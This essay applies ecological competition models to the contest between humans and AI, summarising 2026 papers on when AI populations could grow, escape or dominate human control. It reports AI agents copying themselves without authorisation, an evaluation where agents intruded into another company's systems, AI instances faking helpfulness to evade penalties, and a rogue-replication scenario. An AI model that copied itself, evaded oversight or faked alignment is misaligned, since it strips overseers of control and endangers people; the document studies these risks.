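DNA evidence weakens the inbreeding part of that explanation. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports on 27 Neanderthals who lived in what is now Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Geneticists found almost no mating between close relatives, even first cousins. Some earlier groups elsewhere were inbred, so this one population can't show whether inbreeding contributed to the extinction of the species as a whole. The finding also doesn't rule out bad luck or the other difficulties of small populations.

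### Was there founder control to overcome?

Disease is the most likely source of founder control between Neanderthals and modern humans. *Disease transmission and introgression can explain the long-lasting contact zone* (Greenbaum, Getz et al., 2019) proposes that infections and interbreeding explain why the border between the two species lasted so long before modern humans spread beyond the Levant. If each species carried diseases that the other tolerated badly, small bands of either would have struggled in the other's territory. Interbreeding could then have spread resistance and removed this barrier. However, climate or chance could also have caused the long delay.

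We can't infer the competition coefficients just from the fact that modern humans replaced the Neanderthals. In the example with 200 Neanderthals and 160 skilled modern humans, both coefficients are 0.5, and the Neanderthals have no founder control even against unskilled newcomers. If both coefficients are 1.5 instead, the Neanderthals keep out small unskilled bands, but the 160 skilled newcomers still replace them. The main difference from the first case is that the Neanderthals fall to ten people in about 190 years instead of 400.

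To tell these cases apart, we would need good population estimates and dates precise to within a century or two for a single region. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that Neanderthals and modern humans coexisted for 10,000 to 15,000 years across Europe and the Levant, but for only a few thousand in western Europe. The two species may not have shared the same valleys for most of that time. Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from a few thousand to 70,000.

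More detailed evidence can narrow the possible explanations for why one population replaced another. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) fits a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations to archaeological data from three cases in which farming spread, to study the roles of growth, competition and cultural assimilation. For the Neanderthals, no one has yet shown that a small number of modern humans living among them would have declined, so we can't count the Neanderthals' extinction as a failure of founder control.

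## Which case of the model would humans and AI fall under?

Founder control doesn't describe competition between humans and AI at present, because AI can't persist without people. People make the chips, supply the electricity and pay for both. If they stopped, the number of running AI systems would fall even if nobody tried to shut them down. Founder control would become possible only if AI could persist without people and a small number of AI systems still couldn't increase among people who opposed them.

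In the model, humans are population 1, the incumbents, and AI systems are population 2, the newcomers. Nobody has measured the competition coefficients between them, and even counting AI systems is difficult.

### What counts as one AI system?

The closest AI equivalent of an individual is an instance, which is one running session of an AI model. A company can run many instances of the same model at once, each on its own task. Lo and Zhao (2026) mention in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.

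In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early estimate of how many copies of an AI could run. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky expected that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

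Recent estimates approach that figure, but they cover the whole industry's chips rather than one developer's. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027 could run enough agents, using the best current models, to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works as many hours as about 4.2 employees, so that is roughly 33 million to 167 million instances. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion instances of a cheaper model.

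But an instance isn't equivalent to a worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) starts from an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. If a token of output equals a token of human thought, that was the work of 80 million people. Dividing the total instead by the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of programming tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million people. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives about 100,000. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

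The unit we use to count AIs doesn't affect which case of the model applies. If we count small instances instead of large ones, the same chips hold perhaps 19 times as many, so K2 is 19 times as large. Each instance does a nineteenth of the harm, so α12 is a nineteenth as large, and α12K2, the harm done by a full AI population, stays the same.

Another option is to count the resources each side holds, such as land, electricity or memory chips. This avoids comparing a person with a program, but it assumes that a gigabyte of memory held by AI leaves one gigabyte fewer for people, exactly as if another person had taken it. Both competition coefficients are then 1, which is too low for founder control.

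It is also unclear which side most AI systems belong to. A company's customer-service agent runs on the company's machines, for the company's benefit, so counting it as a rival of humans would be a mistake. For some purposes, it is better to put people and the AI they control on one side, and AI that people would remove if they could on the other. The second group is called "unwanted AI" below.

### What limits the number of instances?

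AI's carrying capacity depends on chips, electricity and money. Li and Bye base their estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because it currently limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Electricity is another limit. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

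Money may become the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Industry-wide investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that building computing capacity even faster would require dramatic economic changes.

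These limits can all change. The chip maker NVIDIA reports that its newer hardware runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the previous generation, for one model at one required speed. A power supply that limited K2 to 1,000 instances on the older hardware might support up to 20,000 on the newer.

The growth rate, r, is harder to translate. A program that copied itself once an hour would have an r of about 6,000 a year. But each copy needs a chip to run on, and when every chip is busy, a new copy can run only by displacing or slowing another instance. Faster copying then only raises turnover, as in the K form of the equations.

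In the long run, the number of AI instances grows only as fast as the hardware and its efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year per unit of capacity. The world's population grows at about 0.01 a year per head. OpenAI's rate is still far below 6,000, and it measures how fast people chose to add machines, not how fast AI would multiply without people.

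### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips are the clearest example so far of a resource that people and AI both need. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a December forecast from the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and locked-in orders for AI take up about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and a further 16.5% in 2027, about 50% in total.

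Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Total shipments fall much less steeply, from 1.27 billion to 953 million.

Phone makers were buying memory long before the AI boom, but arriving first didn't protect them because AI companies were willing to pay more. Arrival order matters more now that so much supply is under contract. Swain (2026) reported in October, in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, that the memory maker Micron had already committed most of the next year's output. A buyer who arrives late may therefore find little left, whether for phones or AI.

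We can't infer α12, the harm each AI instance does to humans, from the memory shortage. More expensive phones are a real loss, but they hardly affect how many people the world can support. The memory in data centres also serves people, more than a billion of whom use AI. And AI companies compete with each other for memory at least as much as they compete with phone buyers, because they all need the same scarce high-bandwidth memory.

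The limit may also loosen. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, although it expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that manufacturers will eventually build too much capacity. Competition for land or electricity could hurt people more, but higher prices alone would not show that AI harms humans more than humans harm one another.

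### What if AI could maintain itself?

AI's intrinsic growth rate, r2, is negative at present because chips wear out, power stations need fuel and repairs, and AI systems can't do all of this work without people. In Verhulst's form, a population with a negative growth rate dies out whatever the starting numbers, unless its rival helps it. AI could still do great damage before dying out, and the equations don't account for the possibility that the remaining humans would be too few or too scattered to recover.

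If AI gradually took over mining, chip-making and repairs, r2 would rise above zero, and the outcome would depend on how much the two sides harmed each other. In the table, the human growth rate is still 1 and each side's effect on its own members is still 0.001, as they were for the two equal rivals. Strong harm means a12 and a21 are both 0.0015, and weak harm means they are both 0.0005.

| AI's growth rate without humans (r2) | Strong harm in both directions | Weak harm in both directions |
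|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Humans always win | Humans always win |
| 0.6 | Humans always win | Both persist |
| 1 | Starting numbers decide | Both persist |
| 1.8 | AI always wins | Both persist |
| 3 | AI always wins | AI always wins |

With strong harm, founder control is a stage between AI's dependence on people and its dominance over them. Being here first would protect humanity only during that stage. With weak harm, the middle stage is coexistence instead, which could still be bad for humanity. At r2 = 1.8, the human population would fall from 1,000 and settle at 133, alongside 1,733 AI instances.

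### Could people keep a small AI population out?

For founder control to hold, a scarce population of unwanted AI would have to shrink, and there are good reasons to expect this today. People own the land, power stations and chip factories, and their laws let them seize or disconnect machines. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. An unwanted AI would also need hardware to run on, and *The Next Ecology*, a forum post from mid-2026, estimates that one of the most capable models needs a cluster of chips costing about a million dollars.

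In the equations, withdrawing machines raises a21, the harm each human does to the newcomers. This is a form of interference competition, which doesn't depend on people and AI needing the same things.

But a21 is an average over people who act very differently. One person disconnects an unwanted AI while another rents it a computer for profit. If 1,000 people each lower the AI population's growth rate by 0.0015, the total reduction is 1.5, and an AI population with r2 = 1 can't increase from small numbers. If only 900 of them do this and the other 100 each raise the rate by 0.005, the net reduction is 1.35 − 0.5 = 0.85, and the AI population could increase even though nine people in ten oppose it.

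The harm may also weaken as AI changes. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems that undergo Darwinian evolution, with variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. They separate "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where reproduction depends on success in an open environment. They argue that in an ecosystem, any imperfect attempt to remove AI favours the versions that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

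TechRadar reported this work under the headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, though the researchers' arguments in the article draw on bacteria and pests. The headline's comparison fits an ecosystem scenario fairly well, since an invasive species increases from small numbers among established rivals, but it doesn't fit a breeder scenario, where an instance multiplies because people find it useful.

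The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks the breeder scenario still describes nearly all AI, because companies, regulators and customers favour obedient systems and developers retrain models that misbehave. Müller and colleagues object that many independent users now copy and modify freely available models, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan, and their differing tastes led to many types rather than a single aggressive one.

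They agree that AI reproducing without human control would be dangerous, and Boudry expects it to happen at some point, by accident or through malice. They disagree about what would follow. Boudry compares such AI to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe. He argues that docile AI systems would help people hunt down the others.

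Computer viruses are only partly reassuring as a precedent for founder control. They haven't taken over, but they haven't died out, and people keep writing new ones. In the model, they correspond to a small population kept going by inflow. Viruses also lack the general abilities of current AI systems, so we can learn little from them about how fast the harm done by defenders would weaken.

The second condition for founder control is that a small human population would shrink among an established AI population, which no one can test. The condition would not hold if the AI population left people alone, in which case both populations could persist, or if it still needed people, in which case humans could recover once the machines began to fail.

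### Did 100,000 unsupervised instances appear?

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario from 2025, the public release of a capable model leads to the first self-replicating AI without human oversight in mid-2026. About 100,000 instances are running by November. About 70% of them try to earn money, 20% take part in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. The total reaches about a million in early 2027.

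The available evidence suggests that this put the number too high and the date too early. *The Next Ecology* described AI development as still under human control in mid-2026 and expected self-replicating models by the end of 2027. In July, Müller and colleagues wrote in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that "we are still before the catastrophic event". Lo and Zhao's draft of 18 November 2026 still describes humans as having considerable influence over which systems run, get funding and replicate. None of these sources counted the systems in existence, though, and a hidden population could be larger than anyone knows.

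AI has come closer to having the abilities this scenario requires than to forming a population that maintains itself. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they made unauthorised copies. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This was a serious failure of control, but agents in a company's evaluation aren't a self-maintaining population.

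Even 100,000 instances would be only about 0.3% of Li and Bye's low estimate for the best models. Whether the group was growing would matter more than its size. The scenario also doesn't quite describe growth from rarity. People would launch most of the early instances and supply them with money, so the first 100,000 would be partly inflow.

### When would AI win from any starting numbers?

AI would be dominant if the harm ran mostly from AI to humans. People might come to rely on AI so heavily that they couldn't switch it off without hurting themselves, which would reduce the harm from humans to AI. Meanwhile, AI systems might take over more of the electricity, land and income that people live on, which would increase the harm from AI to humans.

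Faster growth could do it too, if that growth added instances without adding losses. Copying onto full hardware doesn't meet that condition, but earning money to pay for more hardware could. Li and Bye note that the revenues of leading developers have recently been growing about fivefold a year. If that rate continued, those revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But customers decide whether to provide that money and companies decide what to do with it, so the growth depends on human choices that AI can't yet replace.

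Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article, describes how people might lose that power through competition. In its example, AI runs two states, and people no longer contribute much to either economy. One state spends heavily on its people's comfort, while the other spends more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first, then do without people altogether. This could happen even if no AI system started out hostile. The article recommends that people try to stay economically relevant.

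Boudry doubts that greater ability leads towards dominance, because chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues answer that general intelligence differs from the traits farmers breed for, because it narrows the gap in intelligence that lets people stay in charge. They also argue that testers can observe only how a complex system behaves, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

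Chess programs are weak evidence because they can't act outside the game, but the limits of current agents are evidence against AI dominance today. Epoch AI tested six of the best models on its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. An AI population that had to run chip factories and power grids would need to do much more than Epoch's work, reliably and for years.

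### Could both sides benefit?

For now, people and AI mostly help each other. People provide chips, power and repairs, and AI does work that people want. The Lotka–Volterra equations can represent this mutual help with negative competition coefficients, so that each member of one population raises the other's growth. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that the two might eventually become so interdependent that natural selection acts on them as a single unit.

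Suppose AI can't maintain itself and would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year without humans, but each human adds 0.0005 to its per-head growth rate. Among 1,000 humans, a few AI instances would grow at −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 a year. If AI has no effect on humans, the AI population settles at 300. If each AI instance adds 0.0002 to the human per-head growth rate, both populations end up larger, at 1,067 humans and 333 AI instances.

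If AI depends on people, they have some protection even if it harms them. In this example, the AI population shrinks whenever there are fewer than 400 humans, so the human population can't settle below 400, however harmful each AI instance is. AI would then resemble a parasite that needs its host, and Boudry notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that can't recover from failures without people also doesn't drive the human population to zero.

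That protection disappears if AI becomes able to maintain itself. Lo and Zhao also point out that an AI system can need people without gaining an advantage by helping them. If everyone benefits from one helpful system, its selfish competitors share the rewards without using their own resources to help. Helpful systems gain an advantage only if people direct their support towards them, and people may stop trying to tell which systems deserve it.

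Two independent populations could also coexist by needing different things. The Scientific American article observes that machines don't need oxygen or food, and that new ways of living haven't eliminated all the old ones, as when bacteria persisted after animals and plants appeared. Machines might leave Earth to people and use the Sun's energy elsewhere. But having different needs would keep mutual harm low only while AI could expand without taking what people need.

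### Rivalry, cooperation and deployment

Verhulst's form separates three influences on the contest that arguments about AI often run together. A few AI instances among an established human population grow at

r2 − a21 r1/a11

Rivalry among humans raises a11, which lowers the barrier to AI. If people hold one another back, through war or by ruining each other's businesses, fewer people or resources are left to keep a newcomer out.

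The effect of AI instances on one another, a22, doesn't appear in the expression. Cooperating, or at least staying out of each other's way, doesn't help instances increase from very small numbers, because they hardly ever meet. If they depended on each other's help, they would do worse when rare, as with any strong Allee effect. But cooperation lets an established AI population grow larger, which makes it harder to displace.

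Starting from the equal rivals, with both growth rates at 1, suppose that rivalry among humans raises a11 by a fifth, or that cooperation among AI instances halves a22:

| | Equal rivals | More rivalry among humans | More cooperation among AI instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per head of a few AI instances among humans | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| AI instances needed at once to displace the humans | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
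| Yearly inflow of AI needed to displace the humans | 50 | 18 | 36 |
| Humans needed to displace an established AI population | 1,000 | 1,667 | 4,000 |

If a11 rises by more than half, the first row becomes positive and humans lose their protection. Halving a22 never removes that protection, but it halves the landing AI needs and quadruples the number of humans needed to reverse an AI victory. Cooperation also lowers the inflow AI needs, because a steady supply keeps AI from staying rare.

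Rivalry among people can also raise the inflow. Müller and colleagues warn that markets may reward companies more for releasing AI early than for making it safe. In the equations, this effect is separate from a higher a11, and the two add up. A race between countries could make people less able to resist AI and also lead them to deploy more of it.

Human deployment may matter most of the three, because AI doesn't need to be able to grow when rare if people keep adding it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will, at least initially, decide which AI systems get computing power and so which lineages expand. Data centres already hold millions of instances that would never have become numerous by themselves. If AI later became able to survive without people, it would start from those numbers rather than from one escaped copy.

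Humans control AI deployment, so they can reduce it when AI becomes harmful, unlike animals on an island, which can't stop ships from bringing competitors. Humans would have to act in time, because between equal rivals, stopping deployment no longer changes who wins once AI instances outnumber humans.

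## What do population models of humans and AI find?

In three models of humans and AI published in 2026, being here first gives humanity no protection by itself. In one, a small AI population dies out because its members are too few to help one another enough. In the other two, people's safety or prosperity depends mainly on whether AI still needs something from them. Starting numbers affect some outcomes, but none of the models has founder control between humans and AI.

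### A threshold that comes from cooperation

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a population of misaligned AI agents, meaning agents with goals their developers didn't intend, would grow by itself. They count an agent only if it is running and can help to add more agents. Their equation is

τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ]

where N is the number of agents. In each interval of length τ, the agents make one joint attempt to add to their number. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ of its agents, for instance because people shut them down or because they use up their computing budget.

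The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ, the break-even probability. If the agents worked separately, each would have the same chance of success regardless of how many others there were. A population of ten would then grow or shrink at the same rate per head as a population of ten thousand, so only each agent's ability would matter.

Cooperation makes p rise with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which a larger group can explore further. In their model, each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion:

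1 − p(N) = (1 − p0) (N/N0)^(−β)

Here p0 is the chance of success for a test group of N0 agents, and β is the collaboration gain. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical number:

N_crit = N0 × [(1 − p0)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even probability is 20%, and β is 0.035. The chance of failure therefore has to fall from 90% to 80%. Each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.035), or about 0.976, so this takes nearly five doublings, from 16 agents to about 463. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, the growth rates are:

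| Agents | Chance of success | Growth per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | −4% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |

A developer who tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink, although 1,000 identical agents would increase.

The critical number makes this a strong Allee effect, as with the bacteria that needed a minimum density to make their medium alkaline. The effect is named after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with his colleague Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. In a weak Allee effect, company also helps a population, but there is no threshold because even a few individuals can increase.

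### Why the threshold isn't founder control

Newcomers in Crawley and Tanaka's model need large numbers because they rely on one another's help, whereas under founder control it is because the incumbents harm them. Its equation has no human population, and people affect the result only through the loss rate, μ.

The test from ecology is to put the same few newcomers in an empty habitat. Suppose people cause a quarter of the losses in the example and then stop opposing the agents. The loss rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and the critical number from 463 to 82, but ten agents would still die out. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, by contrast, ten newcomers in an empty habitat always increase.

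Human resistance still has a large effect on the critical number. If μ rises by a quarter, to 0.25, the critical number rises to about 2,900. If μ falls by half, to 0.1, it drops to 16. If μ is at least as large as κ, no population of any size can grow. The critical number is this sensitive to μ because β is small, so it takes many more agents to raise the chance of success slightly. But the number of people matters only if more people cause the agents more losses, so even a billion people would offer no protection if they ignored the agents.

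The interval τ has the same role as the growth rate r in the K form of the competition equations. It is outside the bracket, so more frequent attempts speed up both growth and decline without changing the threshold. As with r, this depends on what stays constant. If people remove agents at a steady rate per day, halving the interval also halves the losses per interval, which lowers the critical number in the example from 463 to 16.

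A steady inflow can overcome this kind of threshold, as it can under founder control. With κ at 1, net losses are largest at about 167 agents, when the population loses nearly five per interval. If people added five new agents every interval, the population would slowly pass the threshold of 463 and then grow without further additions, although a single group of 400 would die out.

### How reliable is the figure of 463?

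Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a way to frame the question, not as a forecast. The critical number depends heavily on β, which they estimated from OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a computer-security benchmark, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, those values give critical numbers of about 1,780 and 88. Each estimate uses only three group sizes, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents can add to their own population.

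The result also changes if large groups cooperate badly. If useful work rises more slowly than the number of agents, in proportion to N^0.72, the critical number rises to 1,714. If useful work levels off, there may be no critical number, because even an unlimited group might not reach the break-even probability. If agents in very large groups hinder each other, the population may grow only within a certain range. In one example, it grows only between 761 and 2,610 agents, so it would settle at 2,610.

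The main version has no carrying capacity, because κ stays constant as the number of agents grows. It also keeps μ constant, which assumes people react no more strongly to 10,000 agents than to ten. If larger populations were easier to detect, μ would rise with N and growth would be harder to sustain.

Even with these gaps, a test on a small group can't show that a large one is safe. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing group size gradually under controlled conditions and estimating the critical number again for each new generation of models. In the example, if the success rate of 16 agents rises from 10% to 15%, the critical number falls from 463 to 90.

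### When does helping people pay?

Lo and Zhao model both populations and make AI depend on people. They follow lineages, families of AI instances that share an underlying model. Over many cycles of training and deployment, the lineages that multiply fastest take over. An instance can spend everything it earns on multiplying, or it can spend a fraction c on a service to people.

In a normal cycle, helping only slows a lineage down. But in each cycle, with probability q, something disables all of a lineage's instances together, such as a fault in the software they share. People then restore instances and favour the ones that helped them, so helping acts as insurance against these failures.

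Take the simplest case, in which AI can't restore itself and people restore all the helpful instances and none of the selfish ones. Let f be the share of instances that help. After a failure, the size of the lineage is proportional to f. In a normal cycle its growth is proportional to 1 − cf. Because growth compounds, the lineage that does best in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

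q log f + (1 − q) log(1 − cf)

The slope of this expression is zero when q/f = (1 − q)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = q/c. If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping reduces an instance's earnings by 10%, a fifth of the winning lineage's instances help people, even if the instances don't care about people or plan ahead. A lineage with no helpers would die at the first failure, while one made up entirely of helpers would fall behind in normal cycles.

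Human mistakes weaken this incentive, because selfish instances then get restored without paying the cost. With the same figures, helping disappears unless people judge instances correctly more than about 86% of the time. AI's own ability to recover weakens it too. If people judge perfectly,

f = q/c − (1 − q) hA/hH

where hA is how much an instance can restore without people and hH is how much people can restore for it. In the example, helping disappears once hA reaches about a fifth of hH, long before AI can recover as well without people as with them.

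People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful instances in normal cycles. If they judge helpfulness perfectly and the reward at least makes up for what an instance loses by helping, the winning lineage is one in which every instance helps.

### How AI numbers dilute human support

People may be able to restore only a limited number of instances, so each instance gets less help from them on average as AI multiplies. Suppose people can restore 1,000 instances in total after a failure, and AI can restore a tenth of its own. With 1,000 instances, hH is 1 and the formula gives a helping share of about 10%. With 2,000, hH is 0.5 and the share is below 1%. Above about 2,040 instances, helping no longer has a net benefit.

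Only the number of AI instances has changed here. Lo and Zhao prove that if AI can keep growing without human help, its numbers eventually pass this point and stay above it. If it can't, failures may repeatedly bring its numbers back down, and helping can return.

Starting numbers can also matter among people. Telling helpful AI from selfish AI takes effort. If the people who make that effort get enough extra benefit from it, their share of the population grows only when it is already above a critical level, because a few people can't change how AI behaves. Below that level, they disappear. This is the same positive frequency dependence as in founder control, but the competition is between people who make the effort and people who don't.

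Punishing selfish AI more harshly doesn't always help. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge a tenth of instances. Helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Real helpers do best only if the penalty for seeming selfish is between about 12% and 56% of growth. If the penalty is lighter, openly selfish instances do best. Fakers do best if it is heavier, because people sometimes punish real helpers by mistake but never catch the fakers. Harsher treatment in this model can therefore change which kind of AI increases, whereas in the competition equations a higher a21 (the harm each human does to AI) always makes it harder for AI to increase.

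### When both populations change

Some helpful AI behaviour may survive without being enough to keep people alive. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population would grow steadily without AI. Helpful AI activity speeds up this growth and selfish activity slows it down, and both effects increase with the number of AI instances per person. When the two effects are equally strong and can increase without limit, and AI can outgrow people without human help, people survive in the long run only if at least half of AI activity is helpful. With the one-fifth share from the earlier example, they would go extinct.

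Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameter values. When people offered only restoration, selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of them. This rose to 36% when people also rewarded helpful instances with a fifth of their normal earnings. Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration, and nobody has measured the real values, so neither percentage is an estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

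Changes in the two populations can reinforce each other. In this part of the model, one repair can serve every AI instance, as a software patch does, so adding instances no longer reduces the human support each one gets. A larger human population can do more repair work, so AI instances benefit more from helping people. More instances then help, and the human population grows further. The reverse can also happen: a smaller human population can do less repair work, so AI instances benefit less from helping, and the human population shrinks faster.

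If AI can grow quickly without people, its numbers rise in either case, and the outcome for humans depends on a race. At first there is little AI per person, so people can increase even though too few AI instances help. If their growing numbers make it worthwhile for enough instances to help before AI becomes too abundant, they keep growing. Otherwise, they usually decline towards zero. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only the timing of failures, and humans won the race within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one run that went well for humans, five failures held AI back during the first human generation, compared with one in a run that went badly.

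In these models, a larger initial human population makes helping more beneficial from the start, and a smaller initial AI population gives people more time. But the established human population never keeps AI out. The best outcome for humans is to grow alongside a growing AI population, and a large enough head start helps humans only by making AI more useful to them.

### Why fully dependent AI can't drive humans to zero

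The outcome is different if AI can't restore itself at all. When selfish AI reduces the human population, people can do less repair work, so each failure removes more of the AI. Eventually there is so little AI per person that the human population recovers. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI then grew back and the cycle began again.

They prove that the human population can't dwindle to zero under these conditions, but the proof needs several assumptions:

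- AI has no ability to recover without people, and shared failures keep happening.
- People's ability to restore AI falls to zero as their own numbers do.
- There is an upper limit to how much AI can lower human growth in one generation, however numerous it is.

The proof gives people less security than it first seems to, because its third assumption rules out a sudden catastrophe in which AI kills everyone before the next failure. The equations also let the human population recover from a fraction of a person, whereas a few scattered survivors might die out, especially if humans also have a strong Allee effect.

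Most of the model's results also assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever is most advantageous. Lo and Zhao estimate that this adjustment could take 12 to 45 human generations in the cases they simulated. It can also be much faster. If helping reduces an AI's copying by 5% per cycle and brings no advantage, and there are 50 AI cycles per human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish instances falls to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation.

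### How much can people bargain for?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether people would stay at least as well off as they were before AI, which is a higher standard than survival. In the model, people get a share x of a fixed supply of resources and AI gets the rest. Without people's cooperation, AI produces only a fraction θ of what it would produce with their cooperation from the same resources. This fraction measures AI's independence, from 0 if AI can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

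Suppose AI cares nothing for people. If it cooperates, it keeps a share 1 − x and uses it at full productivity. If it goes without them, it has all the resources but produces only θ as much. Cooperation is better for it only when x is below 1 − θ. If people need a share x_h to be as well off as before, a bargain that benefits both sides can exist only if

θ < 1 − x_h

AI may also have to leave people some minimum share to keep their labour and institutions going. If that minimum is larger than x_h, it replaces x_h in the condition.

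AI can make people's resources more productive, so that people need fewer of them to be satisfied. Under the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, if productivity rises fivefold, people need only a fifth of the resources. A good bargain is then possible until AI can do 80% as well without people as with them.

The condition doesn't depend on how capable AI is, because doubling AI's capability doubles what it produces both with people and without them. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI would also become more independent, and this independence eventually rules out a good bargain. If new kinds of work kept AI dependent on people, the bargain could last.

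People have a second source of leverage if they can make a breakdown in cooperation costly for AI. Call this cost γ, measured as a fraction of what AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. AI can then prefer a bargain that keeps people as well off as before only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

If AI is fully independent and people need a fifth of the resources, γ must be above 0.2 to protect them. Suppose γ is 0.3 today. If AI's output rises tenfold and people can still inflict only the same absolute loss, γ falls to 0.03 and the protection is gone. Even before then, AI would be better off without people, so the relationship would no longer benefit both sides.

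Leverage makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. If AI has all the bargaining power, people get only enough to keep them working or what they would have had without a deal, whichever is better for them. If several groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Rivalry among humans therefore weakens their position in this model too, even if no group harms another.

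### Founder control between two kinds of AI

Mohseni's bargaining model doesn't include population sizes or arrival dates, so a head start helps people only if it gives them something to withhold. Starting numbers do matter in a separate result about two kinds of AI. Aligned AI leaves resources for people, while misaligned AI keeps everything. If each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps, misaligned AI spreads unless someone detects and penalises it.

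Suppose aligned AI leaves 20% of its resources to people, and other AI systems do the monitoring. When all the monitors are aligned, a misaligned system loses an average of 50% of its resources, so it does worse than an aligned one. But as misaligned systems spread, fewer monitors do their job, and the average penalty falls below 20% once more than 60% of the systems are misaligned. Misaligned systems therefore die out if their share starts below 60% and take over if it starts above that.

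This is founder control, because neither kind can increase when it is rare. It benefits whichever AI systems fill the population first. If people do the monitoring and detect misaligned systems equally well however common those systems are, there is no such tipping point. Whatever its starting share, misaligned AI then loses if the average penalty is above 20% and wins if it is below.

### Would independent AI have a reason to harm people?

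Mohseni cites *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) for the opposing view. In the discussion below the post, Barnett argues that as people lose influence, AI will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of people in modern cities, so hardly any city dwellers have a motive to attack them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

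Barnett considers the objection that AI might treat people the way humans treat wild animals, which they kill incidentally when they clear forests, but doubts this would happen. A critic in the same discussion replies that AI systems that cared nothing for people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. Barnett expects AI to create so much wealth that people could still have something like a comfortable retirement.

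Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have. Growth can also reduce the share of resources needed to satisfy people, but that doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to satisfy them. AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

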